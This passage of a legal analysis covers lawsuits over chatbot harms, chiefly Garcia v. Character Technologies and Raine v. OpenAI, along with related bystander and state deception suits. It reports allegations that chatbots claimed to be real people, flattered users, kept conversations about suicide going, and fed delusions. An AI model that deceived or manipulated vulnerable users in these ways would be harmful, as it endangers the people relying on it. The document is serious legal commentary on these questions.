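*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), written by Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, is the source for the following account, which no jury tested. Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He talked mostly to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations became sexual. By early summer he spent much of his time alone in his bedroom, and he quit his school basketball team. He lost sleep, and his school cited him six times for lateness. A therapist who saw him five times that winter diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media, without knowing he used Character.AI. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. Five days later he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with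 a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, and died by suicide soon afterwards.

Garcia's lawyers argued that the company had built its chatbots to pass for people. The chat window looked like an ordinary messaging app, and three dots appeared before each reply as if someone were typing. Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real. The lawyers also alleged that the Daenerys chatbot kept bringing up suicide after Sewell mentioned it, and they blamed programming that makes a character pursue a subject the way a person might.

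Garcia also alleged that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages, gave parents no controls and had no effective way for users to report harm. App stores listed it as suitable for 12-year-olds until the summer after Sewell's death.

In the complaint, Garcia's lawyers proposed seven alternative designs. The company could have restricted the app to adults, charged everyone the $9.99 monthly fee as a rough age check, put warnings inside the app, removed the human-like features, or added reporting tools, parental controls and more protective default settings. The lawyers did not mention memory or a limit on conversations among the seven, although they objected elsewhere that the company advertised characters that "remember you" and encouraged minors to chat for hours a day. They also alleged that the company had emailed Sewell several times, but they used this to show that it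 did business in Florida rather than to claim a defect. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, delivered to a Senate subcommittee the following September, Garcia (2025) did name memory and long conversations among the features that hook children. The case that Judge Conway ruled on was mainly about human-like design and missing protections for minors.

### A product, on one condition

The defendants had moved to dismiss, so Judge Conway had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered which claims the law would recognize if Garcia proved those allegations.

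Character Technologies argued that it provided a service, not a product, which would have ended the strict liability claims if the court had agreed. Florida's highest court follows an older Restatement that does not define "product" and gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judge Conway therefore looked at other courts' rulings. Those courts had generally refused to treat ideas and images as products, even when a mother blamed a video game for her son's fatal stabbing. They had split over social media, and Conway cited the Oakland ruling that examined each function separately.

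Her closest Florida authorities were weak. One was a 2022 ruling by a state trial judge that the Lyft app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver who was allegedly distracted by the app. The other was a recommendation in a federal case against Grindr over missing age checks, which no judge had adopted before the parties agreed to end the case.

Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She gave examples of allegations about content and about design but did not classify every allegation in the complaint. The table also includes some allegations she did not classify.

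| Allegation | Side of the line | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with some characters | Expression | Judge Conway's example |
| Characters' remarks about suicide | Expression | Judge Conway's example |
| No check on users' ages | Design | Judge Conway's example |
| No reporting tools | Design | Judge Conway's example |
| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Design | Judge Conway's example |
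| Human mannerisms, such as stuttering | Design | Judge Conway's example |
| Dots that imitate typing | Probably design | They belong to the interface and contain no words |
| No parental controls | Probably design | They resemble the missing age checks |
| Characters that insist they are real people | Uncertain | The company allegedly programmed this, but the insistence consists of words |
| Returning to suicide after a user mentions it | Uncertain | The habit may be programmed, but nobody can identify it without reading the conversation |

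Judge Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, since everything a chatbot writes depends on how someone built it. In *Lemmon*, the speed filter case, the Ninth Circuit found a similar connection too loose to support a Section 230 defense, and it is just as loose when a plaintiff relies on it. The reasoning is most convincing for the missing age check, since a check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app. It is much less convincing for the stuttering, which is part of the text.

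Legal publications have described the holding in incompatible ways. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news item, reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech, and that Google is liable because of its involvement. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* extends the ruling to software in general. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* limits it to defects that arise from the app's design.

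The ruling supports Winston & Strawn's reading, because a product liability claim based only on what the Daenerys character told Sewell would not meet Judge Conway's condition. Mealey's was wrong about the rest too, because Judge Conway postponed the speech question and held only that Garcia had alleged enough against Google. Garcia's side also overstated the result. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the judge as reaching the question of whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. Her product holding concerned the app, and she did not decide whether anything was defective. She did not apply the consumer-expectations or risk-utility test, or assess any of the seven alternative designs.

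### Negligence, warnings and deception

A negligence claim does not depend on whether the app is a product, but Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not normally hold anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide, except those who have custody of the person, such as a hospital. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son, but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Conway noted that she had cited no legal authority for this argument.

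The judge instead found a duty under a broader Florida rule. Anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway. This rule is more useful to later plaintiffs than a duty based on custody would have been, because it could apply to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Those plaintiffs would have to show that the company could foresee the harm.

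The failure-to-warn claims also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's technology, but Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring such an allegation. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers.

Human-like design also supported a claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. She did not specifically allege that he believed the "therapist" characters were licensed. A deception claim like this avoids the dispute over what counts as a product, but it depends heavily on what the characters said.

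The judge rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and Garcia was neither the target of the conduct nor a witness to it.

### The speech defense

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users have a right to receive what the characters write. Litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights, but Judge Conway let the company do so, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer. She added in a footnote that the chatbot has no rights of its own because it is not a person.

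The company still had to show that the characters' output is speech. Garcia had argued that it is not, and that the Constitution would not protect such harmful output even if it were, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). The company responded by comparing the output to characters in video games and conversations on social media, both of which courts have protected. Judge Conway wanted to know how the output resembled them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Character Technologies could presumably have said the same of its product, which consists of characters and dialogue, but the judge found that it had not developed the comparison.

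Judge Conway turned instead to a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform uses an AI tool to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that example than to an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a particular view. So early in the case, she wrote, the court was "not prepared" to rule that the characters' output counts as speech.

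That left the question open, and the company could have raised the defense again later. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the ruling is mistaken. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. That criticism is fair, because Barrett was writing about AI that takes down other people's posts, while Character.AI writes its own text, and Judge Conway did not explain why the two should be treated alike.

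Targeting features did not help Garcia on the First Amendment question. Judge Conway described the whole lawsuit as an attempt to restrict access to the app and its output. She separated the missing age checks from the conversations only when she reached the question of whether the app was a product. *Garcia* is therefore not authority that a feature claim avoids the First Amendment. It is also not authority on Section 230. The judge never mentions that statute, although Garcia's lawyers had pleaded that Character.AI creates its own content and that her claims did not arise from anyone else's.

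### Google as a component supplier

Garcia also sued Google, which argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left in November 2021. Google began selling cloud computing to their company in May 2023. In August 2024 it rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a license to the startup's model.

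That license made Google a customer for the model, not its supplier. Garcia claimed that Google technology had gone into the app before then. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in building the component into the product and the combination creates the defect.

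Google answered that the app contained none of its proprietary parts. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not be a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips. Judge Conway held that this was enough to allege substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier case, where a company's work with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats was not enough.

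Shazeer later contradicted part of this under oath. In an August 2025 declaration attached to Garcia's Senate testimony, he said the model drew on research he had published while at Google but used none of Google's trade secrets or proprietary code or data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had provided most of Character Technologies' computing power until March 2023. As a defendant who had returned to Google, he had an obvious interest in saying so. But if a jury had believed him, Garcia's theory would have come close to the version the judge said would fail.

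Judge Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim required Google to have had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and to have given substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its chatbot models. On substantial help, the judge noted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas Twitter, in a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorist content, had offered the same service to everyone.

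The component theory suggests a rough scale of risk for firms that license models. A laboratory that only publishes a paper has supplied no component. One that licenses its own model to a companion app has supplied a component, and could be liable if the model itself is defective. If the defect arises only from the way the app uses the model, liability depends on how closely the licensor was involved. Selling standard access on the same terms to any developer looks more like supplying the car seats, while sending engineers to tune the model for a romantic character looks much more like participation. Unfortunately, helping a customer add safeguards could also count as participation, so a cautious licensor might prefer not to help.

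Judge Conway did not consider models that anyone can download, although according to the complaint, Character Technologies had stopped building its own models by late 2024 and was using open ones such as Meta's Llama.

### The attempted appeal and the settlement

*Garcia* does not bind other judges, even in the same district, because it is a federal trial court ruling. Its publication in the Federal Supplement (785 F. Supp. 3d 1157) does not change that. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Judge Conway's court, would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Florida Supreme Court has final authority over what counts as a product under Florida law. Judge Conway could also have revised her order at any time before a final judgment.

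Character Technologies asked the trial judge for permission to appeal immediately. A judge can grant this if an early answer to a controlling and debatable legal question might significantly speed up the case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that people could otherwise use lawsuits to force developers to remove views they dislike. Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an appeal. The judge refused. One of her reasons, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), was that the lawsuit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her.

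In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to attract more lawsuits. He thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or the lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

Garcia still had to prove causation. In September 2025 her lawyers told the court that their most significant evidence so far was a message Sewell had sent to his chatbot character minutes before he died. Although the case was about design, they were relying on the conversation to connect the app to the death. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

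The case ended before a jury could hear that evidence. In CNN's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy reported that a January 7, 2026 filing showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants had also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) described a settlement in principle that the parties still had to finalize and that still needed court approval. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause. The agreement left undecided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death and whether Google had supplied any part of it.

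Foreseeability is also at issue in a newer Florida case. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court there to dismiss a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Judge Conway based the duty in *Garcia* on a foreseeable risk, but the person who died in that case was the app's user. A plaintiff who relies on her reasoning after a shooting must extend it to harm that a user does to other people.

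## The ChatGPT lawsuits, from Raine v. OpenAI to the state attorneys general

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, whereas Character.AI is made for talking to invented characters. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Later plaintiffs have made many of the same allegations.

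### What the Raines allege

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed that October by the family's lawyers (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025), alleges that Adam was confiding in ChatGPT by late autumn 2024, and that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March, often past two in the morning. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

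Adam Raine's parents bring seven claims. Two are strict liability claims, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, and two more are negligence claims on the same grounds. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The last two are for the parents' own loss and for what Adam suffered before he died, and they depend on proof of the others.

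The lawyers blame five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for making him dependent on it: a persistent memory that OpenAI turned on by default, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, replies that invited another message, and availability at any hour. The list does not include unprompted messages. The lawyers also do not ask for a cap on hours, although a product that is available all night has no conversation limit.

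Most of the Raines' argument about defects concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. They allege that from July 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

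That history gives the Raines a stronger example of an alternative design than most product plaintiffs have. If OpenAI had already released a version that refused, it would struggle to argue that such a version is impractical. The Raines' lawyers add that ChatGPT still refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and they argue that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. They also propose age checks, parental controls and instructions that put suicide prevention first.

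OpenAI can still argue that the old rule was worse for users. A flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and a jury applying the risk-utility test would have to weigh that. The family's own evidence doesn't entirely support refusal either. Their lawyers cite a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying it is not human and referring the user to someone they trust or a crisis line, which is more than the old "I can't answer that." But under *Barker*, OpenAI would have the burden of defending its design once the Raines had proved causation.

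The Raines want the court to order age verification, parental consent, alerts to parents, fixed refusals, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits. OpenAI could do all of that without changing GPT-4o's memory or making it less warm, so a verdict for the family would not necessarily mean that jurors thought either feature defective. Their main proposed alternative, automatically ending conversations about self-harm, also depends on the subject of the conversation, because the software must first detect what the chat is about. A time limit would support a clearer claim about a feature because it would work the same way whatever the subject.

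Under the consumer-expectations test, the lawyers argue that consumers expect a chatbot not to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage him to harm himself, and expect its safety features not to weaken during normal use. For the second expectation, they cite a post from the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The first expectation looks stronger after the ruling on the Tesla that a toddler drove, because jurors need no technical knowledge to hold it. The second is debatable, because people expect a safety device to keep working, but few have any idea how a language model behaves after several hundred messages.

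The Raines' lawyers give inconsistent dates for the removal of the refusal rule. In their factual account, OpenAI dropped it in May 2024, before Adam was a regular user. In the design claim, they put the removal in February 2025, two months before his death, and elsewhere they connect that month's change to the jump in his use. If OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024, its removal can't explain why he used ChatGPT so much more the following spring, and a worsening illness is an obvious rival explanation. The Raines could still argue that the older version would have refused him from the start.

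### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025, mainly by disputing causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it.

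The hundred referrals are probably OpenAI's strongest evidence, but they don't contradict the family's theory. The Raines accept that ChatGPT could mention outside help, but complain that its instructions made it continue the conversation afterwards. A jury could see the referrals as warnings that Adam ignored, or as evidence that the software repeatedly detected a crisis and kept the conversation going.

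His earlier suicidal thoughts are a harder problem for the family. They have to show that a safer version of ChatGPT would have made a difference to a boy who, according to OpenAI, was already at serious risk.

OpenAI also claimed that Adam's harm resulted, "in whole or in part", from his misuse of the product and from unauthorized, unintended or unforeseeable use, according to TechSpot. The company pointed out that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm, and that users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

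This argument is weak as a complete defense. A manufacturer must design for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and the rule against discussing suicide and the alleged instructions on how ChatGPT should respond when people did both suggest that OpenAI foresaw such conversations. The words "in part" may help the company more, because a California jury can reduce damages by the user's share of the fault, even under strict liability. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

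The two sides also disagree about which conversations matter. OpenAI (2025) said the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December 17 update, it said the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Although the case is nominally about design, both sides expect the transcripts to help them.

### Seven more lawsuits and one judge

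In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Megan Garcia, filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the seven concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT harmed them.

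Survivors have an advantage over bereaved families because they can testify about what a feature did to them, as K.G.M. did about infinite scroll. But negligence law limits claims for purely emotional injury, so a survivor with no physical harm may have a harder time than a family suing over a death.

The Shamblin complaint suggests another way to prove causation. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If a plaintiff can show that someone used the older version without trouble and deteriorated after the upgrade, jurors can compare the two designs. The comparison is suggestive evidence at best, because an illness can begin at the same time for other reasons.

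The lawyers behind the seven cases asked for a single judge to manage them together with *Raine*. Their petition attributed the same five features to ChatGPT in nearly the same words as the Raines' complaint, and noted that the cases involved the same version of the same product and the same defendants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces their breakdown of the eight lawsuits. Five included wrongful-death claims, two concerned minors, and four relied on negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide, and a claim that depends on the assisted-suicide law is very different from a claim about a memory setting.

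Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431) began with twelve cases, because four more plaintiffs had sued in the meantime. Each case remains a separate lawsuit with its own facts, although news accounts often call them "consolidated". Dismissing one family's claim for lack of evidence about causation would not dismiss the others, but a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would affect nearly all of them.

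OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued first and stood to lose time. Judge Murphy paused every case until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a discovery motion or pursue a challenge to a complaint.

At a hearing on July 24, 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that the roughly two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By then some plaintiffs were also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. On August 4, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to avoid undue disagreement, according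 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs' claims were valid. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 cases in the proceeding when she was appointed.

The newer complaints follow the same pattern. Tech Justice Law's June complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lists the same seven claims as *Raine*. On October 14, the organization and its co-counsel filed four more lawsuits in San Francisco, which they expect to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT,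 and that it led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. He objects to what the chatbot told his son. When that report was published on December 1, 2026, the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### A product or a "software-based service"

Judge Murphy's order is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI does not accept that ChatGPT is a product. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Judge Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims will fail.

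Two rulings by California trial judges help OpenAI, though neither binds him. One is Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling on social media platforms. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, decided in March of that year, another court had dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". The court's reason was that Facebook connects its users with one another. ChatGPT does not do that, so a plaintiff can argue that *Jacobs* has little to do with a program that writes its own replies. The Raines also stress that OpenAI sells ChatGPT to a mass market, and that Adam paid for a monthly subscription. (People pay for services by subscription too, so this second point doesn't get them far.)

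If the argument failed, plaintiffs would lose the advantages of *Barker* on hindsight and the burden of proof, but they could still pursue negligence claims. K.G.M. won her verdict on negligence alone, and the Raines also plead negligence.

National Law Review describes another difficulty, which would remain even if ChatGPT were a product. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. This strengthens Ramakrishnan's doubts about asking jurors for an alternative design. But it matters much less for the Raines' main allegations, because people at OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, turned memory on by default and decided which conversations the software would cut off.

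### Claims by people who never used ChatGPT

The Raines plead that OpenAI owed a duty of care to "all foreseeable users". Someone attacked by a user would have to rely on a wider duty.

Strict liability may protect such people. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an alleged defect in its drive shaft veered into oncoming traffic, and the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders. It reasoned that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. But the car itself did the damage in that case, whereas a chatbot injures a bystander only through a person who decides to act. A company will argue that this decision breaks the causal chain.

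Negligence law normally imposes no duty to control another person or to warn of what that person might do. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI took on a similar role by letting ChatGPT act as a confidant, though ChatGPT has no therapist's training or license. The simpler argument is that OpenAI is more like the maker of a dangerous product than a stranger who failed to intervene, because ChatGPT itself made the user more dangerous.

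Either way, the plaintiff has to show foreseeability, and the result depends on how specifically a court defines the danger. OpenAI could surely foresee that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would be violent, but a plaintiff would find it much harder to show that the company could foresee a particular attack.

| Lawsuit | Injured person | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, California state court | A user's mother | Joined the coordinated proceeding, February 3, 2026 |
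| Soelberg estate, federal court in San Francisco | The user himself | Judge refused to pause or dismiss the case, April 13, 2026 |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI*, federal court in Florida | A victim of the Florida State University shooting | OpenAI moved to dismiss, September 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the first seven in federal court in San Francisco | People shot in a Canadian town | Families filed further lawsuits by September 2, 2026 |
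| Anonymous woman, California state court | A user's former girlfriend | Temporary order against the user's account, April 13, 2026 |

The first two cases concern the same events, and news reports often confuse them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). This case, brought on behalf of a non-user, is in state court.

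Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that case because of the state lawsuit. A federal judge may step aside for a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve the federal case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) adds that he distinguished the harms, which were violence against another person in one case and suicide in the other. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or his mother. The two estates should be treated separately because of that difference, since a court could hold that OpenAI owed a duty to the son but not to his mother.

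Adams's estate has some advantages over her son's. She did not use ChatGPT, so she could not have misused it, and she never agreed to the terms that OpenAI cites against Adam Raine, so they cannot bind her. Her estate can also argue that she was not a random victim, because the delusions were allegedly about her. A claim for failure to warn is harder, because a warning on Soelberg's screen would have protected her only if he had heeded it or if she had learned of the danger some other way.

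In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which Law360 reported, relies on the narrower view of foreseeability, which requires a sign of the particular attack. A judge who requires only a general risk, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*, might find the plaintiff's allegations sufficient. Under the narrower view, the judge would need evidence about what the gunman typed and what the company saw of it.

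Plaintiffs say they have that kind of evidence about Tumbler Ridge, the town in British Columbia where a shooter attacked a school on February 10, 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April on seven lawsuits by victims' families, which allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. In further lawsuits, families claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended alerting the authorities and that public relations officials overruled the team. OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

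If a jury believed those allegations, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The families also plead that ChatGPT was defective, but their strongest evidence supports negligence because it concerns a decision about one account, not a danger in every copy of the product. That evidence also bears out Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging research, since a company that never monitored for violence would have no flag for anyone to find.

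The stalking case shows that a specific warning can lead to a court order without a decision on whether the chatbot is defective. A woman told a California judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her, and that he would return to it. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on April 13, 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until May 6. OpenAI could comply without changing ChatGPT for anyone else.

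### The states sue over deception and children's data

State attorneys general can avoid most of these problems because they do not have to sue on behalf of an injured person. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight lawsuits that share outside counsel and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe Florida's concerns as similar and note that judges in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

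The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They say the company created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and app ratings of 12+ and 13+. Their examples of harm include suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Their second main accusation is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A proposed class action, filed in federal court in California the day before, also concerns children's data.

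The states cite chatbot features, specifically sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion, as supporting evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix compare this argument to the claims against social media companies. Iowa also has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is unrelated to chatbot companionship.

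As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states have to prove that the company misled people, not that a feature was defective. State laws vary, but the main differences between deception claims and defect claims are fairly consistent.

| Question | Design defect | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| What must be wrong? | The product | What the company said, or left out, about the product |
| Does a safer design matter? | Yes, under the risk-utility test | No |
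| Must the plaintiff prove what caused an injury? | Yes | Generally not, if a state seeks only penalties or an order |
| How could the company comply? | Change the product | Change the product or stop making the claim |

One example in the Raines' complaint works for both theories. Citing a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5, the Raines say that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. To use those figures in a defect claim, the Raines have to show that a better design was available and that it would probably have saved their son. A state would need to find a statement by OpenAI that a reasonable parent would take to mean that the safeguards worked in ordinary use. The lower figure would then be strong evidence that the statement was misleading, and the state would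 not have to reconstruct any individual user's state of mind.

OpenAI's usual defenses are also weaker here. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. It also matters little whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because a business can make deceptive claims about either.

One difficulty for the states is that courts often dismiss vague boasts as sales talk that nobody takes literally, and a description such as "trustworthy and reliable" may count as one. An age rating is more specific, as is the unfulfilled pledge on safety research, but the states may struggle to show that the pledge influenced any parent's decision to let a child use ChatGPT.

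A claim about children's data requires even less evidence about how the chatbot behaves. A state would have to prove that OpenAI took a child's data without the consent the law requires, but not how warm ChatGPT was to the child or whether the child was harmed. That makes the claim easier to win, but a win would not establish whether warmth or memory is dangerous.

The private plaintiffs also plead deception. The Raines allege under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while concealing what it could do. They could recover only Adam's subscription fees under that claim, but the law also allows an injunction, through which they seek much of what they want OpenAI to change. A state that wins on deception can also obtain an order against the misleading statements, though a company could comply with a narrow order by rewriting its marketing and leaving a sycophantic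 model in place.

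## Persistent memory

ChatGPT's persistent memory is software, separate from the language model, that saves notes about a user and adds them to later chats as text. The model keeps nothing from one chat to the next. Jurors deciding whether the memory is defective will need to know what it stores and how that information reaches later chats.

### How a note reaches a later conversation

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in January that her sister never listens to her. The chatbot answers that the sister, who has a new baby, may just be exhausted. In March the woman starts a new chat and asks whether to skip her sister's birthday.

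1. Extraction. The software reduces the January chat to short notes, such as "feels ignored by her sister".
2. Retrieval. When the March question arrives, the software looks for notes that seem related to it.
3. Formatting. The software puts those notes, often as a bulleted list, into the text that the model receives along with the question.

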